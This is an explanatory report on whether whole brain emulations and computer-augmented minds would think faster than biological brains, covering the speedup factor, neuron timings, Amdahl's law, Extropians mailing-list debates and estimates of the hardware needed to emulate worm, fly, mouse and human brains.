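# Would an uploaded or augmented mind run faster than a biological brain?

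## What does it mean for a mind to run faster than a brain?

An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a hypothetical mind that runs as software and reproduces the working of one particular scanned brain. An augmented mind, which is closer to what exists today, is a person's mind with computing hardware attached and the biological brain still in use. Electronic parts switch far faster than nerve cells, so some people expect such minds to think thousands or even a million times as fast as a person. Others expect the first ones to start near human speed. "Faster" can mean several things, and the answer depends a good deal on which meaning is used.

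### Uploads, augmented minds and the speedup k

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from an Oxford workshop, describes the uploading procedure most people have in mind, in which someone scans a brain in fine detail and uses the scan to build a software model that behaves, on suitable hardware, much as the original did. Sandberg and Bostrom call the model an emulation if it has all the relevant properties of the brain, including its internal chain of causes, and a simulation if it has only some of them. They count an emulation as successful if its behaviour matches the original's, "possibly with a speed difference". The same mind could therefore in principle run faster, slower or at the same speed as before, depending on its substrate (the physical material that does the processing, here chips in place of neurons).

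One number, the speedup k, describes an upload's pace. It is the number of seconds of mental activity the upload completes in one second of clock time. At k = 1 the upload runs in real time, and at k = 100 it gets through an eight-hour working day in 4 minutes and 48 seconds. k can also fall below 1, and Sandberg and Bostrom think early emulations are likely to run slower than a brain if computing power turns out to be the scarce resource. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) similarly treat the subjective duration of an experience as clock time multiplied by the speed of computation.

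We can use k to check descriptions of very fast minds. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) quotes a passage from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which a mind at k = 10,000 watches a dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from table height, which would feel like a little over one hour at that speed. In the same passage, the mind writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. This fits the speed better, since four hours at k = 10,000 would give the mind about four and a half years without sleep.

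A mind's speed in this sense is separate from how fast time seems to pass. A stimulant can make a person's thoughts race while their brain cells keep signalling at about the usual rate, and an upload might not notice its own speed. An emulated brain needs a body and surroundings, which can be simulated, and if these run at the same k, everything looks normal from the inside. They would have to run at roughly that pace, because Sandberg and Bostrom point to evidence that people deprived of sensation or movement develop mental deficits within a few days, and at k = 100 three days of the upload's time pass in 43 minutes.

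An augmented mind has no single speedup factor k. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, describes biological brains surrounded by artificial extras such as computer agents, visual pre-processors and local stores of information. The extras can run at any speed, but the brain keeps its own rate, so the mind's overall speed on a task depends on how much of the work the brain has to do. For example, such a person might look up a date a thousand times faster than before but still take as long as ever to decide whether to believe it.

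The line between uploaded and augmented minds is blurry. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, discusses "exocortices", implants that would connect to a brain and gradually take over the work of its cortex. A person with enough of these would be close to an upload. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, even use "uploading" to mean a complete merger of brain and machine. At the other extreme, some philosophers hold that objects outside the body can be part of a mind, a view that Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, illustrates with a mobile phone. On that view, augmented minds are already common. The important distinction for speed is whether living tissue still does some of the mind's processing.

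### Serial speed, throughput and quality

Suppose someone has a hundred times the hardware needed to run one upload in real time. They could try to run that upload at k = 100, or they could run a hundred copies of it at k = 1. Either way, the machines complete a hundred hours of mental activity every hour. The first option increases serial speed, because a single train of thought goes a hundred times faster. The second increases throughput, because more trains of thought run at once, though none goes any faster. Bostrom and Shulman treat the number of copies separately from the speed of each because running a hundred copies for an hour doesn't give any of them a hundred hours of life.

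The difference between one fast mind and a group of slower ones matters more for some tasks than for others. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact online. One person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner. Ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one, depending on how much they differ and whether they can divide up the search. A group needs a task that splits into parts, has to spend effort communicating, and can't finish any single piece of work as quickly as a fast individual. The notes conclude that one fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, except possibly work that benefits from people who know different things. That exception seems large for uploads, since copies of one person all start out knowing the same things.

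Small gains in serial speed also add up. Sotala calculates that a mind that runs 10% faster than a rival gains more than a month over it in a year.

Quality of thought is separate from speed and quantity. The reading-group notes compare a baker who bakes a cake faster, one who bakes more cakes and one who bakes better cakes. An upload at k = 1,000 with only the original person's abilities would reach the same conclusions and make the same mistakes as that person, but sooner. Mandelbaum uses the term "weak superintelligence" for human-level intelligence at much greater speed. The categories overlap, however. Sotala suggests that extra parallel hardware might act like a larger working memory and let a mind weigh more considerations at once, improving its decisions without speeding up any thought.

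Parallel hardware can also increase serial speed, up to a point. A computer that simulates a brain has to update billions of cells for each moment of simulated time, and dividing the cells among more processors makes each moment take less clock time. But steps that depend on earlier ones must still run in sequence, however many processors there are. The online essay *How smart could a superintelligence get?* guesses that one neuron "deciding" whether to fire would probably take not well over a thousand transistor switches in a row, if engineers built as much of the circuit as possible into the hardware, though it notes that scientists have no agreed figure. If the guess is anywhere near right, the brain does far more work in parallel than in sequence, which favours high serial speeds, provided that the processors can exchange results quickly enough.

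### The brain's own timings

Nerve cells signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In *Firing Frequency Maxima of Fast-Spiking Neurons in Human, Monkey, and Mouse Neocortex*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2016) recorded from 92 human fast-spiking neurons, inhibitory cells with the narrowest spikes in the cortex. The cells were in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from patients, most of whom had epilepsy. The researchers increased the current into the cells until the spikes began to fail. The average spike was 0.27 milliseconds (ms) wide. At their limit, the cells averaged 338 spikes a second over half a second, or 453 a second based on the shortest gap between two spikes.

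Most cortical cells are slower. In the experiments of *High-frequency, high-intensity electrical stimulation selectively activates human fast-spiking interneurons*, human pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, kept up with 20 pulses a second. At 50 or 100 pulses a second, their firing fell back to about the same rate as at 20. Typical rates are lower than maximum rates and harder to determine. *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia* draws on recordings from resting macaques, in which even fast-spiking cells fired only about 10 times a second. Because these were monkey cells from outside the cortex, the figure gives no more than an order of magnitude. Still, dividing a chip's clock rate by "the firing rate of a neuron" gives answers about 45 times apart depending on whether that rate is taken to be 10 or 453.

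Signals between brain cells travel along fibres and cross synapses, where one cell releases a chemical and the next responds. Sandberg and Bostrom assume a speed of 100 metres a second for the fast fibres, which lets a signal cross the brain in about 1 ms. Thin fibres without the insulating sheath called myelin are some 500 times slower, at about 0.2 metres a second according to *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*, a study in mice. In that study, a flash of light on the animal's hand produced activity in the part of the cortex that handles touch after 15 ms, and in the neighbouring motor area 10 ms later. The signal moved between the two areas at an effective 0.14 metres a second, a figure that includes synaptic delays, each commonly on the order of a millisecond. In humans, a signal takes about 20 ms to travel from the hand to the cortex.

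The whole loop from eye to finger takes far longer than any of its parts. In *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015) had 1,469 adults press a mouse button as soon as a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The average time was 231 ms, including about 18 ms of delay from the monitor and mouse. The researchers used a separate tapping test to estimate how long each person needed to start a finger movement. Subtracting that time gave an estimate of 131 ms for detecting the bull's-eye, which leaves about 100 ms for the movement.

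A faster upload would have to shorten all the internal intervals by the same factor. *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain* points out that transmission speed decides whether signals reach a cell together or one after another. A cell often responds differently in the two cases. If the fibres sped up and the cells did not, signals would arrive at the wrong moments and the result would no longer be the same brain. To run k times faster, the computer has to finish the calculation for each simulated moment in 1/k of the time that the moment lasts in a brain. It does not need a wire for every fibre to do this.

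| Interval | In a brain | At k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Width of a fast-spiking cell's spike | 0.27 ms | 0.0027 ms |
| Shortest gap between its spikes | 2.2 ms | 0.022 ms |
| Delay at one synapse | about 1 ms | about 0.01 ms |
| Crossing the brain on a fast fibre | about 1 ms | about 0.01 ms |
| One centimetre along a thin fibre | 50 ms | 0.5 ms |
| Detecting a bull's-eye | 131 ms | 1.3 ms, if the eye is simulated too |
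| Moving a finger to press a button | about 100 ms | 1 ms for a simulated finger, much longer for a real one |

Speeding up an upload need not change its neurons' firing rates in brain time. A cell that fires 10 times per second of brain time still does so, but at k = 100 the computer has to handle 1,000 of its spikes per second of clock time.

### Latency, bandwidth and synchronisation

A computer big enough to run an upload would probably consist of many processors, and an augmented mind has at least two parts, the brain and the hardware attached to it. Three properties of the connections between these parts matter. Latency is the delay between sending a signal and receiving it. Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second. Synchronisation means keeping the parts in step, so that each acts on inputs from the right moment.

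Singing "Happy Birthday" over a video call can show the effects of bandwidth, latency and synchronisation. Low bandwidth blurs the picture and thins the sound, and a better internet subscription will fix that. It may not reduce latency, which is the fraction of a second before each voice reaches the others. Because of this delay, every singer hears the rest late and slows down to let them catch up, so the song keeps slowing and the group loses synchronisation. They can regain it if everyone waits for the slowest connection before each new note, but then the song can go no faster than that connection allows.

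The same trade-off applies when several processors share a simulated brain. At a speedup of k = 100, a signal that takes 1 ms to cross a real brain must get from one processor to another within 0.01 ms of clock time, however much data the link can carry. If the signal arrives late, either the receiving processor waits for it, which lowers k, or the processor continues without it and the emulation no longer matches the brain it copies.

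### Amdahl's law

Often only part of a task can go faster. Take a piece of work that a person needs one hour to finish, and let f be the share of that hour that nothing can accelerate, perhaps because it goes on waiting for an experiment or for another person. The remaining share, 1 − f, runs k times faster and so takes (1 − f)/k of an hour. The whole job now takes f + (1 − f)/k, and the total speedup is

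1 / (f + (1 − f)/k).

As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, so the total speedup never exceeds 1/f. With f = 0.2 and k = 1,000, the job takes 0.2 + 0.0008 = 0.2008 of the original time, which is a speedup of 4.98. At k = 100, the speedup is already 4.8. Making the mind ten times faster than that gains almost nothing, because it already spends nearly the whole job waiting.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after a 1967 paper on programs that run on several processors. Sotala also states the law for parallel processing, but uses f for the share that *can* run in parallel, the opposite of how this report uses f.

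Suppose that a mind at k = 1,000 took the reaction-time test but still had to press the button with a human finger, and that none of the 100 ms of movement could shrink. (Some of it surely could, since the brain accounts for part of that time.) Then f is 100/231, or 0.43, and the mind would respond at most 2.3 times as fast as an ordinary person, although it might have noticed the bull's-eye almost at once. The same mind doing mental arithmetic would have an f close to zero and could use nearly all of its speed. Because f depends on the task as much as on the mind, a single figure for "how fast an upload is" can mislead even when k is known exactly.

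Sotala cites a reply to Amdahl from a 1988 paper by Gustafson: people who get more processors usually take on a larger problem instead of solving the same one faster. The parallel part of the work grows while the serial part stays about the same, so the serial part matters less. A fast mind could likewise spend its waiting time on other work, or on thinking harder about what to try next. This would raise its throughput and perhaps the quality of its decisions, but the result it is waiting for would not arrive any earlier unless the extra thinking let it avoid some of the waiting.

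## Why do some expect enormous speedups and others a start near human speed?

Writers about uploading often take great speed for granted. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* describes "a vast population of hyperfast thinkers" and offers only faster hardware as the explanation for their speed. For some people, speed is the reason to attempt uploading. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion of a plan to upload people before 2040, opens with the hope that AI safety researchers could get more done if someone "simply" ran them faster.

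Some of the largest figures come from the Extropians mailing list, a 1990s email forum for enthusiasts of life extension, space settlement and uploading. In the thread *Uploading*, Chris Hind (1996) quoted a poster who considered immortality and a billion-fold speedup a rather limited gain. The poster estimated that uploads might need 100,000 years to work out how intelligence operates, or about an hour of our time. That conversion is correct, as an hour at that speed equals about 114,000 years. Hind's own claim, that more would happen in one second than in all of human history, is harder to defend. A second would equal only 32 years, so the claim would require a great many such minds working at once.

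### The clock-speed argument

The simplest argument for an enormous speedup is that chips cycle far faster than neurons fire. A neuron's top firing rate is commonly put at about 200 times a second, while an ordinary chip runs at about 3 billion cycles a second, 15 million times as fast. Henson (2012), in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, gets a smaller ratio of one million. He accepts that the brain has no central clock, but infers from people's reaction times that it behaves roughly as if it had one running at 200 cycles a second. He compares this with a chip running at 200 million cycles a second, which he points out is slow for a chip.

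This division wrongly treats one cycle of a chip as equal to one firing of a neuron. A chip can do something like add two numbers in a cycle, while a neuron combines signals from thousands of other cells. A better estimate would use the number of cycles a chip needs to compute what the neuron does.

Hanson, in *Scales*, a chapter of his book *The Age of Em*, includes that number. His calculation has four steps:

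1. A real neuron usually seems to take at least 20 milliseconds (ms) to react to its inputs.
2. The fastest electronic circuits switch in about 1.5 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), which is more than 10 billion times faster.
3. Suppose that a program whose parts run in parallel can compute one neuron's firing in 10,000 of these cycles. It would then need 15 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).
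4. Dividing 20 ms by 15 nanoseconds gives 1.3 million, so the emulation would run about a million times faster than a brain.

Hanson uses 10,000 cycles as an example, not a measurement, and finds it plausible because quite complex parallel programs can run in that many cycles. He concludes that speedups of at least a million times seem feasible if energy and cooling are cheap enough for people to use the fastest circuits at a profit. Otherwise, he expects a lower speed to make economic sense.

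More generally, if each cycle lasts t seconds and a firing takes n cycles, then k = 0.02 / (n × t). The table below shows k for three kinds of circuit. The middle row uses 100 billion cycles a second (100 GHz). In the thread *uploading* (1999), Eugene Leitl, a frequent contributor to the Extropians list, gave this figure as a rough upper limit for individual processors, even ones built with nanotechnology.

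| Circuit | k at 1,000 cycles per firing | k at 10,000 cycles | k at 1 million cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest circuits, 1.5 picoseconds a cycle | 13 million | 1.3 million | 13,000 |
| 100 GHz, 10 picoseconds a cycle | 2 million | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| Ordinary chip at 3 GHz, 333 picoseconds a cycle | 60,000 | 6,000 | 60 |

Even the lowest figure in the table is 60, so the argument would still hold if the cycle count were very wrong. It is much more sensitive to the assumption of unlimited hardware, in which each neuron has its own circuit and all the circuits work at once. If a 3 GHz processor had to take turns on 10,000 neurons, k at 10,000 cycles per firing would fall from 6,000 to 0.6, and the upload would be slower than the person it came from.

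The 20 ms figure is also generous. A fast-spiking cell's spike lasts only 0.27 ms, so an emulation might have to update each cell about every 0.1 ms to get the timing right. That makes 200 updates in 20 ms, so 10,000 cycles would allow 50 per update. That might be enough for a purpose-built circuit, but most general-purpose programs would need more.

Nobody knows how much detail each update would have to include. One participant in the davidad discussion gave about a 30% chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would delay an uploading project. Another thought that glia might do a sizeable amount of computation, but slowly compared with spikes, so modelling them would take a lot of memory and relatively little calculation. If so, an upload that included glia would need more memory but wouldn't necessarily run much slower.

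*Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a blog post about minds on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate neurons directly, reaches a million-fold speedup by a different calculation. It estimates that a whole thought would take a thousand cycles or fewer, at billions of cycles a second. A thousand cycles at 1 GHz take a microsecond, so a million-fold speedup implies that the same thought takes a brain about one second. The agreement with Hanson supports the figure less than it seems to, because he starts from circuits several hundred times faster and counts the cycles for a single firing.

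Signals also have to travel between the simulated neurons. Hanson gives speeds of 0.5 to 120 metres a second for human nerve fibres and about half the speed of light for circuit boards, which is about a million times faster than the fastest fibres and 300 million times faster than the slowest. Signal delays would therefore allow a speedup of about a million in a machine the size of a brain. A smaller machine could go proportionally faster, while one a hundred times as wide as a brain would be limited to a speedup of about 10,000.

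The proviso about energy matters because faster processors can use more energy for each second of an upload's experience. In Hanson's early estimates for uploads on tiny mechanical computers, an upload's speed rises in proportion to the speed of its processors, while their heat rises with the square of that speed. Processors at half speed would give off a quarter of the heat, so each second of the upload's experience would take half as much energy. Someone with a large electricity bill might therefore prefer many slow processors to a few fast ones. This need not slow the upload down, as long as there are enough processors to make up the difference.

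### Fast parts in a slow system

The clock-speed argument had early critics on the Extropians list. In August 1996 Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the Oxford roadmap, mentioned that processor power doubled every 18 months while medical knowledge took five years to double. Leitl (1996), in the thread *soft incremental uploads*, answered that "processor power" was one of the oldest myths in computing. The clock rate describes only how quickly the chip can act, while measurements of a whole system vary greatly with how close the data it needs are. He thought that improvements in memory were already levelling off, that connections leaving the chip were far slower than those inside it, and that a shared data line of any size would have problems running above 100 million cycles a second.

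Suppose a processor takes 1 nanosecond to update a simulated cell, but first has to wait 9 nanoseconds for the cell's data to arrive from memory. Making the processor a thousand times faster cuts the total from 10 nanoseconds to 9.001, so the simulation runs only 1.11 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law again, because the faster processor does not shorten the wait for memory. The ratio of transistor speed to neuron speed does not predict how fast such a machine would run, because its transistors are idle most of the time.

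Leitl also predicted that clock rates would stop rising at about 2 GHz and that further gains would require very many processors working in parallel. His estimate was too low, as desktop chips now exceed 5 GHz. But clock rates did level off in the 2000s, and manufacturers began putting more processors on each chip.

Sandberg (1996) replied that this was probably mainly a programming problem, since people are not very good at inventing parallel methods and most of the obvious ways to do things are serial. He asked how anyone would run a word processor on a massively parallel network. Leitl was more pessimistic. He called parallelism a blind spot in Western thinking since antiquity and traced programmers' habits to the time when a "computer" was a clerk who did calculations one step at a time.

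Their worry applies less to uploads than to word processors, because the brain already works in parallel and nobody has to invent a parallel method for it. Leitl made this point in 1999, when he called the brain a classic case of a massively parallel system whose parts interact mostly with their neighbours. He was answering Hal Finney, another regular on the list, who had pointed out that a few long connections can still slow everything down. After each step, every processor has to wait in case a message arrives from a distant one. Usually none does, and the wasted time grows with the size of the network. Leitl proposed to avoid the shared step by building the brain's connections directly into the hardware, so that each simulated spike would take its own time to travel along its path.

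Others on the list accepted the speedup but doubted its value. In the thread *Uploading, info theory, and threads of consciousness*, James Rogers (1996) wrote that a brain with every neuron replaced by an optical switch would resemble a '286, a personal-computer chip from the early 1980s, running at 500 MHz. It would be fast but would still have its old design. In a later discussion on the list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), the novelist Vernor Vinge likewise called faster uploads only weakly superhuman.

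In the same discussion, Hanson also questioned more broadly whether faster processors speed up progress at all. He argued that human progress sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while brains stayed the same speed. Computers became vastly faster over the twentieth century without much change in the rate of progress. Finney replied that the computers of 1998 might still have added too little to human brainpower for the effect to show. That is a fair answer to the point about computers, but it doesn't address the one about brains. Factors other than the speed of thought might likewise limit progress in a society of fast uploads.

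### The case for starting near human speed

The opposing view has no standard statement. Its parts are spread over posts and essays from the 1990s and 2000s, often by people who didn't share its conclusion. Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Early uploads and augmented minds would need every bit of substrate they could get. *This is a limit while computing hardware is scarce. How to divide the hardware among minds is a choice.*
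2. Their sensors and processors would be scattered over long distances. *This is largely a choice. The delay between distant parts is a limit.*
3. They would have to keep track of the physical world and the people in it. *The pace of the world is a limit. How closely to follow it is partly a choice.*
4. So, at first, they would run at about the speed of a biological brain.

Robert Bradbury, another contributor to the list, gives the clearest support for the claim about hardware. Someone had asked whether an upload running 1,000 times faster than a person should earn a minimum wage of $5,500 an hour instead of $5.50. Bradbury (2000), in the thread *upload only small part*, doubted that the first uploads would have that problem. They would need very large computers, which "don't come cheap", and data centres to house them. Even running in real time would take significant progress in hardware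 and a clever way of simplifying what the brain does. He imagined an advertisement promising uploads that they could watch the rest of the world age 50 years in one minute, which corresponds to a k of about 1/26,000,000.

Leitl (1996), in the thread *Programmed Ignorance, Uploading & Speed Limits*, also expected uploads to compete for computing resources and bandwidth. A few months earlier he had estimated that storing a fairly accurate copy of a human brain would take more memory than flat semiconductor chips could provide. He expected leaner designs to crowd out the ones nature had produced, and did not conclude from the memory estimate that uploads would run at human speed.

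Scarce hardware limits the total amount of mental activity, but it does not by itself determine how fast any one mind runs. In a scenario from the forum page *seq rerun emulations go foom*, a company has an upload running in real time and knows that a competitor is only days behind. The chief executive spends the rest of the year's computing budget on rented machines to run the upload at 1,000 times real time (k = 1,000) for an hour, and hands over control of the company for that hour. The upload gets almost six weeks of thinking done, though its average speed over the year might look unremarkable. The scenario requires that the work can be spread over a thousand times as many machines with little loss, and that enough machines are available to rent.

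Whether hardware is scarce also depends on which technology arrives last. If scanning and brain models are ready first, people will start making uploads as soon as computers can barely run them, and k will begin at 1 or below. If computers improve for decades before neuroscientists have the scans and models they need, the first upload may have plenty of cheap hardware available. Hanson considers this possibility in *If Uploads Come First* and notes that political delays to uploading would make it more likely, since computers would keep getting cheaper in the meantime.

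The pace of the biological brain, which Rogers called "tissue speeds", can also limit augmented minds. He thought a person who could plug into a computer network but still had to process everything at tissue speeds would gain little more than very nice visualisation software. He allowed that AI systems could help by sorting the information first and taking over some of the mundane thinking. He was not making a prediction about uploads, which have no tissue.

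Only the need to deal with other people and with machines gives uploads a reason to run at human speed in particular. Scarce hardware and long distances could leave k at 0.001 or 50 as easily as at 1. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson argues that an upload could do the book-learning for a new job very quickly, but that people learn most jobs by watching and working with others. At first, most of those others would not be uploads, and the physical processes they managed would suit human speeds. He concludes that being very much faster than that "may not be worth the cost of the faster hardware".

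Hanson's argument is the closest thing to a full statement of the near-biological view, and it is about which speeds would be profitable. He doesn't rule out early uploads running faster. The advantage of speed also varies greatly with the job. In the same essay, he expects uploads to do well early on at work such as writing novels and doing mathematics, which can be done with only crude contact with the world. A mathematician running at 100 times biological speed (k = 100) could finish a year's work in under four days without waiting for anybody, whereas a factory supervisor at that speed would spend most of the time waiting for the machines.

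### Scattered minds and compact ones

Long delays between the parts of a mind might seem a reason to expect it to run slowly. Rogers raised such delays in 1996 while discussing whether an AI could arise by itself on the internet. He wrote that an intelligence spread across many places would need some synchronisation between its parts to act coherently, and that bandwidth and latency would both cause problems. He asked readers to imagine neurons that had to communicate by UUCP, an old system in which computers passed on batches of mail and files, often by telephone. He thought such an AI would behave rather like an ant colony, which shows intelligence as a whole although its parts are fairly stupid.

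Rogers did not expect an AI to stay in that condition. He thought it more likely that one would develop on a single secure network, then expand into the internet while keeping its core in a stable place to coordinate the rest. An upload that wanted to run fast could make the same choice if spreading out slowed it down.

To illustrate the trade-off, Bradbury (2002), in the thread *Uploading*, imagined spreading all of a brain's neurons through the solar system and connecting them by laser. The mind could still work if its neurons fired slowly enough to match the delays. At some distance between neurons, the time saved by replacing chemical synapses with light would exactly offset the longer journey, and the mind would run in real time. If the neurons were any farther apart, it would be slower than a brain. Someone could also pack the neurons into a sugar cube. The densest minds would have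 the shortest delays and so would produce the most new information per unit of time.

Bradbury's own reason for scattering a mind was safety. In a post the day before, he had argued that a mind in one place always runs some risk of destruction, while almost nothing could destroy a mind that filled the solar system. But such a mind would think much more slowly, and he suspected that the safest minds would also be the poorest. In the same thread, Mike Lorrey (2002) suggested another reason, that a thousand copies of a person would gather experience a thousand times as fast and could then merge it back into one individual. Bradbury agreed that scattered agents would collect more, but pointed out that some part of the mind still has to combine what they have learned and settle any conflicts, which it can do quickly if it is compact.

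A mind with sensors in many places can therefore still think fast. If a person has cameras on every continent but keeps the hardware that does the thinking in one room, the delay makes the pictures older when they arrive but need not slow the person's thoughts about them. This doesn't apply to a mind that has to borrow its *processors* from all over the world because no single site has enough, though such a mind would no longer need to be scattered once the shortage ended.

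Parts of a scattered mind could also run at different speeds. Leitl (2002) imagined systems arranged in levels, in which a local unit would deal with an emergency, such as something chewing through a spacecraft's hull, without first exchanging messages with a remote one. Such a system has no single k, because each local unit could be very fast while any decision involving all of them would take as long as the slowest link.

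Henson thought the same delays would lead whole societies to shrink physically. He had long had misgivings about minds made from large collections of computers, because a mind "cannot 'be of one mind'" if much of it is out of date. If everyone ran at k = 1 million, he expected uploads to crowd into settlements a few hundred metres across. He saw the beginnings of this in the stock market, where high-speed trading firms were moving into buildings near New York's main internet connection to save a few microseconds.

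### Slowing down for everyone else

The thread in which Leitl wrote about scarce resources began with a worry about inequality. One poster pictured an elite with the fastest processing and a poor class that had to steal processor time and could hardly contact anyone faster. Dan Hook (1996) thought slow uploads could still publish their ideas, even if real-time conversation was difficult. He also expected uploads to want physical bodies, and thought the faster ones would be better at controlling several at once.

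Leitl disagreed about the bodies. He thought handling matter would be a background task for uploads, and that a body was only an interface to the one reality humans know, while uploads would live in a far richer artificial one. He also rejected the idea that uploads would match their speed to ours to talk with us: "slowing your timebase for them? why, on earth?" He offered little evidence for this beyond his expectation that humans would no longer have anything uploads needed.

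Hal Finney (1997) noted that an upload running a million times faster than a person would find ordinary computers a million times slower, including those simulating its surroundings, so it might have to live in "a cartoon world". It could slow down to get more detailed surroundings, or pay for more hardware. A shortage of hardware may therefore hold back even an upload with no interest in the physical world.

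By 2002, Leitl himself was warning that uploads who withdrew into simulations would lose their hardware to whoever controlled the physical machines. But he still did not expect uploads to slow down to keep in touch with the physical world. A fast upload could find its way around by timing the echoes of light, as a bat does with sound. Light travels about 900,000 times faster than sound in air, so to an upload at k = 900,000 it would seem to move as fast as sound does to us. Such an upload could follow the physical world in extraordinary detail, though it would have to wait a very long time for anything there to change.

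A mind also doesn't have to run at one constant speed. Hind thought that people with fast brains would have to slow down because their bodies could not keep up, but could speed up again whenever someone asked a question, think for as long as they liked, and then reply. At k = 1,000, a half-second pause is enough for eight minutes of thought. An upload could hold a normal conversation this way, and people would notice only that its answers were unusually good.

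Fast and slow minds could also work together. Mark Grant (1996) pointed out that a rich AI a thousand times faster than poor ones could still double its effective processing power by hiring a thousand of them. This would increase its throughput but not its serial speed, and minds near human speed could therefore keep earning a living after much faster ones appeared.

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson expects the advantage of running at human speed to fade as uploads become a larger part of the economy, because communities of uploads could then agree on a faster standard. An upload whose colleagues, suppliers and customers all run at 100 times human speed loses nothing by doing the same. Uploads could also have faster bodies, and he describes human-shaped ones about 7 mm tall that move roughly 260 times faster than we do, with brains that keep up.

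## Would there be enough hardware to run early uploads faster than real time?

The argument that uploads would start near human speed assumes that early uploads would need all the hardware they could get. Whether this is true depends on how much computing one upload takes, and serious estimates differ by a factor of ten million. On the lowest estimate, an AI cluster from 2024 could already run an upload faster than real time. On the highest, all the world's AI chips combined would be thousands of times too slow.

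### How the need grows with detail

A computer can simulate a neuron in more or less detail. The simplest spiking models add up the incoming signals and fire when the total passes a threshold. This takes about 5 arithmetic operations per millisecond of the neuron's activity, according to figures by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich that Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce. In the same figures, the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the flow of charged atoms through channels in the cell's membrane, takes about 1,200. Both models treat the neuron as a single point. Real neurons have long branches whose voltage varies from place to place, so detailed models divide the cell into compartments and repeat the calculation for each one. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that this multiplies the number of operations by another thousand to ten thousand.

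Neuron models that use more arithmetic don't always behave more realistically. Izhikevich's model needs only 13 operations per millisecond, yet it reproduces slightly more of the features he compared than the Hodgkin–Huxley model does (21 against 19). Simpler models like this might greatly reduce the computation uploads need, provided that the details they leave out don't affect the exact timing of spikes.

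Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap describes a series of possible levels for emulating a human brain in real time. The table gives five of them.

| Level of detail | What the computer tracks | Operations per second | Memory (terabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10¹³ connections between groups | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| Spiking neural network | 10¹⁵ connections between single neurons | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
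| Electrophysiology | 10¹⁵ compartments with 10 variables each | 10²² | 10,000 |
| Metabolome | 10¹⁶ compartments with 100 small molecules each | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| Single molecules | 10²⁵ molecules | 10⁴³ | 310 trillion |

Participants in the workshop behind the roadmap mostly expected the level of detail needed to lie somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome, or 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations a second. These figures are rough. For the spiking network, 10¹⁵ connections at 10 operations each, updated 1,000 times a second, come to 10¹⁹, not the roadmap's 10¹⁸. For electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom list 1,000 operations per millisecond for each compartment, which gives 10²¹. Their figure of 10²² is right only if each compartment needs 1,000 operations in each of 10,000 steps a second. The metabolome figure follows from its inputs. Tenfold errors matter little across a range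 this wide, and Sandberg and Bostrom call their own numbers "quite debatable".

Over part of the range from simpler to more detailed brain emulations, memory requirements grow much more slowly than computing requirements. Emulating the brain's electrophysiology takes 10,000 times as many operations as emulating it as a spiking neural network, but only a quarter more memory.

The roadmap also forecast when each level would become affordable. A project with a billion dollars could afford a spiking network in about 2008 if supercomputer prices kept falling as they had, or in about 2023 if prices followed the trend for ordinary computers. The later forecast was more accurate, as El Capitan, an American supercomputer, passed 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 2024, when such machines typically cost about $600 million.

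### A worm, a fly, a mouse and a person

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) made new estimates of the hardware needed for two kinds of brain model. The simpler model has point neurons that fire at a threshold. The more detailed one has Hodgkin–Huxley neurons with five compartments each, and synapses that briefly strengthen or weaken with use. They conclude that a simulated worm or fruit fly brain would fit on one modern graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip AI companies use. A mouse brain would need a small cluster of GPUs, and a human brain a very large one.

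Their charts compare these needs with existing machines. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website that accompanies the report, gives round numbers for the mouse and the human. The table's figures for the smaller animals are calculated from the report's published data, as given in a 2026 forum essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. In the detailed scenario, each neuron requires 3.45 million operations a second, and each synapse requires 80,000 operations a second and 16 bytes of memory. Multiplying these requirements by each animal's neuron and synapse counts gives the totals.

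| Animal | Neurons | Operations per second in real time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | 1.5 × 10⁹ | under 1 megabyte |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 4.5 × 10¹² | about 1 gigabyte |
| Mouse | 70 million | 5–10 × 10¹⁵ | 1–2 terabytes |
| Human | 86 billion | about 10¹⁹ | 1,000–3,000 terabytes |

With exact inputs, the human figure in the detailed scenario is 1.4 × 10¹⁹, and synapses account for 98% of it.

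The computing power needed to emulate even a fly's brain depends heavily on the choice of model. *The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) gives an estimate of 10⁹ operations a second, about 4,500 times less than the detailed scenario. This estimate leaves out all the computation inside each neuron, a simplification the paper describes as almost certainly too severe.

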